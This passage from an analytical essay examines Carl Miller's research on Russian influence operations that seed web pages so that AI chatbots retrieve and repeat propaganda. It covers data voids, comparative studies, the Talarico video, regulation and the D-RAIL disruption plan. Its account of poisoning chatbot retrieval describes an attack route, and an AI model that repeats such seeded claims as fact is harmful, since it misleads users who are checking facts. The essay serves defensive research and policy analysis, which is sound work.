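But an operator who invents a story also creates a data void, because no newspaper has reported on something that never happened. An article about Ukrainian human meat may come up first in a search, whatever the settings on its page, because hardly anyone else has written about the subject. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target data voids or create them. They doubt that the Pravda network does so, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, including stories that the Western press has covered.

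So data voids weaken Miller's claim about technical design more than they weaken his warning. To show that the design mattered, researchers would have to compare similar false stories on pages with and without the features he lists, and neither Miller's essay nor the Euronews article describes such a comparison.

### Why the measured rates differ

Two studies from the autumn of 2026 give much higher figures than 5 percent. The Global Disinformation Index tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics it had chosen because they were data voids. One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian town of Volnoye, which it had not. Over eight attempts, Mistral's answers ranged from an unqualified yes to finding no evidence for the claim. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's Ministry of Defence and added that it could find no independent confirmation.

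*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) is a study for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence. It collected 18,263 responses from four AI assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election and counted how often a response cited a source that a hostile state owned or influenced.

| Study | Questions | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
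| Miller and colleagues | Claims from ten Foundation articles | Serving the operation's aims | 16.6% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 questions on Russian claims, ten of them narrow | Supporting a false claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas | The war in Ukraine, in neutral and slanted wording | Citing a Russian state-attributed source | 18% |
| Global Disinformation Index | Topics chosen as data voids | Repeating a contested or false claim, with or without a caveat | 70% (Claude), 71% (Mistral) |
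| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | Latvia's 2026 election | Citing a hostile-state source | 34.6% in Russian, 9.8% in English, 4.0% in Latvian |

These figures measure different things, so they can't show whether the problem grew between 2025 and 2026. The 70 percent comes from the topics on which chatbots are weakest, and it includes answers like Claude's on Volnoye, which probably would have misled nobody. When Claude repeated a claim, it presented the claim as true 28 percent of the time, and Mistral did so 48 percent of the time. That is about 20 and 34 percent of all their answers, still well above the rate that Alyukov and colleagues found.

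The Latvian figures count sources, and a source from a hostile state may support a true statement. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found the answers generally factual. The gap between languages probably arises because a search in Russian returns Russian-language pages, many of them from the Russian state. Russian-language questions about Sweden's election gave a similar result, 20.9 percent.

Data voids also don't fully explain the Latvian study's findings, since hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented topics. The findings give little support to the idea of a secret campaign either. The rate of hostile-state citations did not rise before the election, and the covert Pravda network supplied only 1 percent of them. The study attributes the citations mainly to the way the assistants choose their sources, as their searches already return state media without anyone manipulating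 the results.

The assistants rarely told users that these sources belonged to a state. The text of the Latvian answers contained few factual errors. Miller described something similar in 2022, when he argued that operations can mislead people with accurate material.

### The Talarico video

The false accusation against James Talarico in October 2026 shows how a data void can open during a real campaign. Researchers linked the video making the accusation to Storm-1516, the Russian operation behind the invented stories about Zelensky. More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account that had posted it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, chatbots repeated the claim the next morning, when no authoritative rebuttal was available yet. Google's AI Overview supported the claim with citations that did not mention the matter, which also shows that a link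 does not prove where an answer came from.

It isn't clear whether Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots. It may have made the video for social media and benefited from the chatbots by accident. That would not be RAG poisoning, though the voter who asked a chatbot got the same false answer either way.

The case also makes the narrow questions in these studies seem less artificial. Few people would ask a chatbot about a candidate's supposed misconduct unless something prompted them, and several hundred thousand had just watched a video about it. It is unknown how many of them then asked, but those who did were probably trying to check whether the accusation was true.

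## What Miller asks of governments, platforms and AI developers

Anyone who checked the Talarico video with a chatbot was following standard media literacy advice, but the chatbot may have misled them. Miller had doubted for years that the public could protect itself from manipulation. In May 2022 he told Mishcon de Reya that intelligence agencies keep changing their methods, and that no one can train a whole population to keep up. He places most of the responsibility for protecting people on platforms, AI developers and states, and wants states to pursue the operators behind the manipulation.

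By 2024 he had softened this position a little. Miller called literacy training and fact-checking essential in his essay on D-RAIL, his strategy against influence operations, but said they would not protect democracy by themselves. Training may be worth more than he allows. He wants responses to make operations costlier and less successful, and an audience that is slightly harder to fool does that, even if it can't match an intelligence agency.

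Miller's case is stronger for chatbots, because users see the answer but not the search behind it. In his September 2026 essay, he added that conventional fact-checking also misses that search, because it examines the content of answers and not which sources the models retrieved.

### Law instead of voluntary action

Miller supports regulation because he saw how technology companies behaved without it. He recalled in 2022 that, ten years earlier, they had sent spokespeople to argue that terrorists on their sites were not their problem. When the companies did act, they chose high-profile issues and the markets where they felt most exposed. He therefore backed the Online Safety Bill, then before the British Parliament, which would make platforms answer to the regulator Ofcom.

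He knew the bill had gaps. It would not deal with disinformation directly, people had argued for years about what "online harm" meant, and the Royal Society had stressed the value of heretical opinions to science. But he preferred an imperfect law that people could keep improving to dependence on distant companies. His reason, given in the 2023 Carnegie Council interview, was that a company will always put its growth and survival first. Many people inside these companies want to fix the problems, he said, but they run up against the legal, public affairs and corporate risk departments.

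The bill became law in 2023 as the Online Safety Act. In Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a minister says the Act treats foreign interference as a priority offence, which gives companies a legal duty to tackle it. This suits Miller's argument better than a ban on false statements would, because the offence depends on a foreign power's involvement.

It also partly answers a common objection to such laws. The Free Speech Union argued in evidence to Parliament that often only time separates harmful content from a credible theory, so platforms that remove material early may suppress something true. This objection is strong against rules about falsehood but weaker against rules about who is secretly behind a campaign. But Miller suggested in 2022 that Britain might need a "digital sedition act" for the worst cases. Such an act would be hard to write without ever catching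 citizens who sincerely agree with a hostile state.

His larger worry in 2022 was that the law would have nobody to act against. After the Capitol riot, Facebook and Twitter removed many extremists, who moved to smaller platforms. Miller thought the next step, services with no company at the centre, was "scarier". His examples were Mastodon, a version of Twitter on which anyone can run a small server, and blockchain organisations that never appear in a company register. "Who do you fine?" he asked. He somewhat overstated the problem with Mastodon, since every server has an operator whom a court could in principle find, although a regulator would struggle to supervise thousands of volunteers.

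### Who should write the rules for AI

Miller said in 2023 that it would be "totally unacceptable" for a handful of companies to make the important moral decisions about AI. He wanted new institutions, including professional codes for developers and a "Royal College for algorithmists". He also wanted more people from the humanities involved in technical decisions, because he feared that engineers who had never seriously studied human beings would make decisions about them.

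His position on openly released models is harder to establish. His *AI* page lists a Demos paper called *Open Sourcing the AI Revolution* among his writing, but doesn't name its authors or describe its argument. In the 2023 interview he described the benefits of wide access in India, where chatbots were translating government services and helping small farmers apply for grants, and said people also worried about bad actors getting hold of the same tools. But he was talking about access to AI services, and noted that the models themselves were not open. His position on open models matters because duties on developers have little force once anyone can run a model privately, and Channel 4's producers needed only half a day to switch to open-source tools.

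Miller helped to test one way of giving the public a say in AI through Recursive Public, a 2023 project by the think tank Chatham House, the AI Objectives Institute and vTaiwan, a community of Taiwanese "civic hackers". OpenAI funded it as one of ten experiments in democratic input to AI. vTaiwan had already run an online debate on Uber among the company's drivers, taxi drivers and passengers, and Miller admired how the group had turned such debates into law.

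The project used the same platform, Polis. Participants read short statements, vote to agree, disagree or pass, and add statements of their own. The software groups people who tend to vote alike and gives most prominence to statements with support across the groups. Suppose 100 people split into groups of 60 and 40. One statement wins all 60 votes in the larger group and none in the smaller, while another wins 35 in the larger and 25 in the smaller. Both have 60 votes, but Polis gives the second more prominence, so participants have a reason to write statements their opponents could accept.

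Just over 1,000 people took part, according to *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023), a report that Miller co-wrote. When participants discussed priorities for governing AI, 307 of their 389 statements won at least 70 percent agreement. They agreed less on the narrower question of whether AI should adapt to local law and culture on subjects such as women's rights. A youth group reached 70 percent agreement on only 2 of 51 statements, while the Taiwanese group did so on 43 of 75, so agreement depended on who was answering as well as on the question.

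Some of the votes would be awkward for a developer to turn into a rule. Participants voted 195 to 74 against the idea that ChatGPT should follow a country's laws even if the country does not respect human rights. But they agreed, by 144 to 106, that its answers in very religious countries should reflect those countries' religious traditions.

The participants were also unrepresentative of the world's population. In the international group, 52 percent came from the UK, about the same share worked in or around AI, and roughly 65 percent were men. Devine and colleagues defend unrepresentative groups as a way to hear from experts and minorities. That defense is reasonable for collecting ideas but less so for claiming public consent.

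The team gave its results to OpenAI, and Miller was listed as a speaker at the company's demonstration day (OpenAI, *Democratic Inputs to AI*, 2023). vTaiwan was still presenting the lessons in June 2024 (mySociety, *Learnings from Recursive Public*, 2024). Taiwan's parliament normally makes the decision at the end of a vTaiwan debate, but the pilot had no equivalent body, so nothing obliged OpenAI to act. Miller had said at the outset that such projects would not solve the problem of the companies' power.

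### The Demos recommendations

*GEO for Geopolitics*, which Miller wrote with two co-authors, moves from who sets the rules to what AI systems retrieve. Miller and colleagues argue that Britain can no longer protect its information environment without securing AI systems too. They address recommendations to three groups, the government, AI companies and civil society, with three aims:

- to strengthen *epistemic security*, meaning the protection of a society's ability to obtain and share reliable information;
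- to disrupt hostile information operations;
- to make AI a trusted source of knowledge instead of a new route for foreign interference.

According to the critical blog flyingpenguin, the report recommends extending platform regulation to language models and calls for "black-lists" of sources. The blog also says that the report was funded by Will Perrin, who helped to design the duty of care behind the Online Safety Act. The funding claim is unconfirmed. If it is true, a designer of platform regulation paid for an argument to extend it, which is a reason to examine the policy advice with care. It would not change how the models answered in the test, which other researchers can repeat.

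The Global Disinformation Index suggested a constantly updated exclusion list of sites tied to hostile states as a possible solution. But in its own experiment, blocking such sites hardly changed how many answers agreed with the false claim. Exclusion lists also have a political weakness, because somebody would have to decide which sites belong on them, and a mistake could hide an honest publisher from millions of users without anyone noticing.

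The same organisation accepts that a chatbot can cite a hostile source if it identifies the source and puts the claim in context. Requiring chatbots to label sources under sanctions would be easier to defend than a ban, because governments publish their sanctions lists and users could still read the claim. Articles copied by an unlisted site would still carry no label.

### A forecast from 2023

Miller told the Carnegie Council in September 2023 that governments would not leave AI alone the way they had left social media alone. He thought politicians had learned from that experience, and said he would be "utterly astonished" if they let AI companies govern themselves. He expected the speed of the technology to be the hard part.

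The forecast has held up well in the EU. The AI Act puts duties on the developers of the general-purpose models behind chatbots, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. It is less clear how far those duties cover RAG poisoning, because the attacker changes web pages, not the model.

Britain has done less. Demos' *Electoral Hallucinations* tested five AI services on one day before the 2026 Scottish election, found them unreliable and asked the government to close a "regulatory gap". The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) finds that responsibility for elections, online safety and platforms is split between institutions whose mandates overlap or are unclear. In 2023 Miller described one likely reason for British caution, saying the country was "absolutely desperate" to attract AI companies and was walking a tightrope between control and investment.

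### D-RAIL, step by step

Regulating platforms and chatbots leaves the people who run influence operations free to try again. Miller published a plan for dealing with them in August 2024, called D-RAIL (Directing Responses Against Illicit Influence Operations). It is based on the premise that influence is "harder to have than to stop". An operator has to buy assets, invent identities, coordinate staff and win attention, and defenders can interfere with each of these.

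The first step is to describe the operation as a chain of eight links, which Miller adapted from a model by Ben Nimmo and Eric Hutchins, who had borrowed the idea from cybersecurity. The second is to find ways to break the chain. The Foundation to Battle Injustice, the fake human rights organisation in the Demos study, is a useful example, but D-RAIL predates that study, so applying it here is an illustration and not Miller's own plan. The network's needs for research, money and feedback are assumed from his general scheme.

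| Link | What the network needs | A possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Acquire assets | Web addresses and hosting | Report the sites to registrars and hosts, citing the sanctions |
| Establish identities | The appearance of a human rights group | Tell people who quote it that Yevgeny Prigozhin founded it |
| Gather information | Knowledge of its audience | Have polling and research firms check their clients |
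| Coordinate | Linked sites that carry the same material | Map the connections and share them with platforms |
| Capture attention | A place in search results and chatbot answers | Ask search engines and AI developers to demote or label the sites |
| Exploit attention | Claims such as the one about human meat | Publish rebuttals that a search will find |
| Ensure longevity | Money and replacement sites | Cut off payments and advertising, and track new addresses |
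| Learn and evolve | Evidence that its claims are spreading | Warn research firms that it might approach |

Miller would judge each response by whether it is acceptable, practicable, effective and affordable, and by its side effects. For example, removing the Foundation's main site would do little harm to anyone else, but might not achieve much if the copies across its network stayed up.

The third step is to keep measuring both the operation and the response. Defenders could repeat the Demos prompts after a takedown to see whether fewer answers served the operation's aims. They would also need to ask similar questions about an operation they had left alone, because developers constantly update their models and the answers might have improved anyway. Miguel Serrano and Sessa, of the research group EU DisinfoLab, offer a method for judging whether a response was worth the resources it used.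 Its indicators include better attribution and deterrence.

In the fourth step, defenders record what they have learned in two shared databases, one of operations and one of responses and their results. The fifth step covers capability and ethics. Journalists, governments and civil society would have to work together, because each can do things the others can't. Responses should be proportionate, affect as few ordinary people as possible and avoid deception.

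D-RAIL fits ordinary propaganda better than propaganda aimed at chatbots. Miller calls winning a busy audience's attention one of an operator's most formidable problems, and that difficulty is the reason for much of his confidence in disruption. It is much less of a problem for an operator whose pages reach people through a chatbot, so influencing people may no longer be so much harder than stopping an influence operation.

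### Doubts about disruption

There is little proof yet that this kind of disruption works. *Counter-FIMI*, a review by NATO StratCom COE, the centre behind the Latvian study, concludes that researchers and practitioners lack clear evidence on which responses work, especially responses meant to disrupt operations. Miller writes in his essay that the Russian operation Doppelganger reacted to sanctions and removals by hiding its tracks better, and spread more disinformation as a result. Sanctions may have made the Foundation's work harder, but they did not end it: the Foundation was already under American and EU sanctions when the Demos researchers found its material in chatbot answers.

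Miller's plan also depends on knowing who is behind an operation, and he admits that this is extremely difficult to work out from online content alone. The Foundation is an easy case because its founder is known. The sites that carry its articles are harder to judge, since an owner might be an accomplice, a sincere believer or someone who copies anything that brings in readers. In his 2022 study of pro-Putin hashtags, Miller could not tie the activity to the Russian state, so a response that required firm attribution could not have started. He wants platforms to share more data with investigators, though he expects that this will only rarely establish who was responsible.

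His support for offensive cyber operations also raises a difficulty, because in 2022 he said he hoped for "a peace in information" and opposed the idea that democracies should wage a better information war. In the same answer he said he would like the British state to be more willing to go after the infrastructure behind such campaigns, and admitted that this sounded strange from a liberal think-tanker.

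The two positions are compatible if one accepts his distinction between attacking an operator's servers and manipulating its audience. In *D-RAIL*, the summary of a talk he gave in November 2024, Miller (2025) calls such responses "asymmetrical", meaning that they fight an information operation by means other than information. But a state that knocks a website offline still silences a publisher, without the court hearing that a legal takedown might involve. Other governments could use the same reasoning against foreign broadcasters they call hostile. The 2024 essay emphasises law, activism, sanctions, removal and exposure, which are easier to reconcile with the peace he wants.

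### Trusted media as a counterweight

Disruption removes material, but readers and chatbots still need something better to find. Global Signals, Miller's October 2026 study with the BBC World Service, concerns that need. According to Miller's website, the team looked beyond known disinformation accounts and examined over 54,000 posts mentioning the BBC across eleven platforms. The team concluded that the BBC protects the information environment by directing attention, shaping how people interpret events and acting as a trusted authority. It also found significant Russian efforts to attack, discredit and impersonate the broadcaster.

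The impersonation is the most telling of these findings, because a fake BBC report is useful only if the audience trusts real ones. The wider conclusion needs more caution, because the BBC took part in research about its own value and because posts are better evidence of how people use its reporting than of whether it changed their beliefs.

Trusted reporting could also fill the data voids where chatbots rely on propaganda. It would work best on real but neglected subjects, such as fighting around a small Ukrainian town. It would work less well against an invented scandal, because people will usually have asked a chatbot about it before a rebuttal is published.
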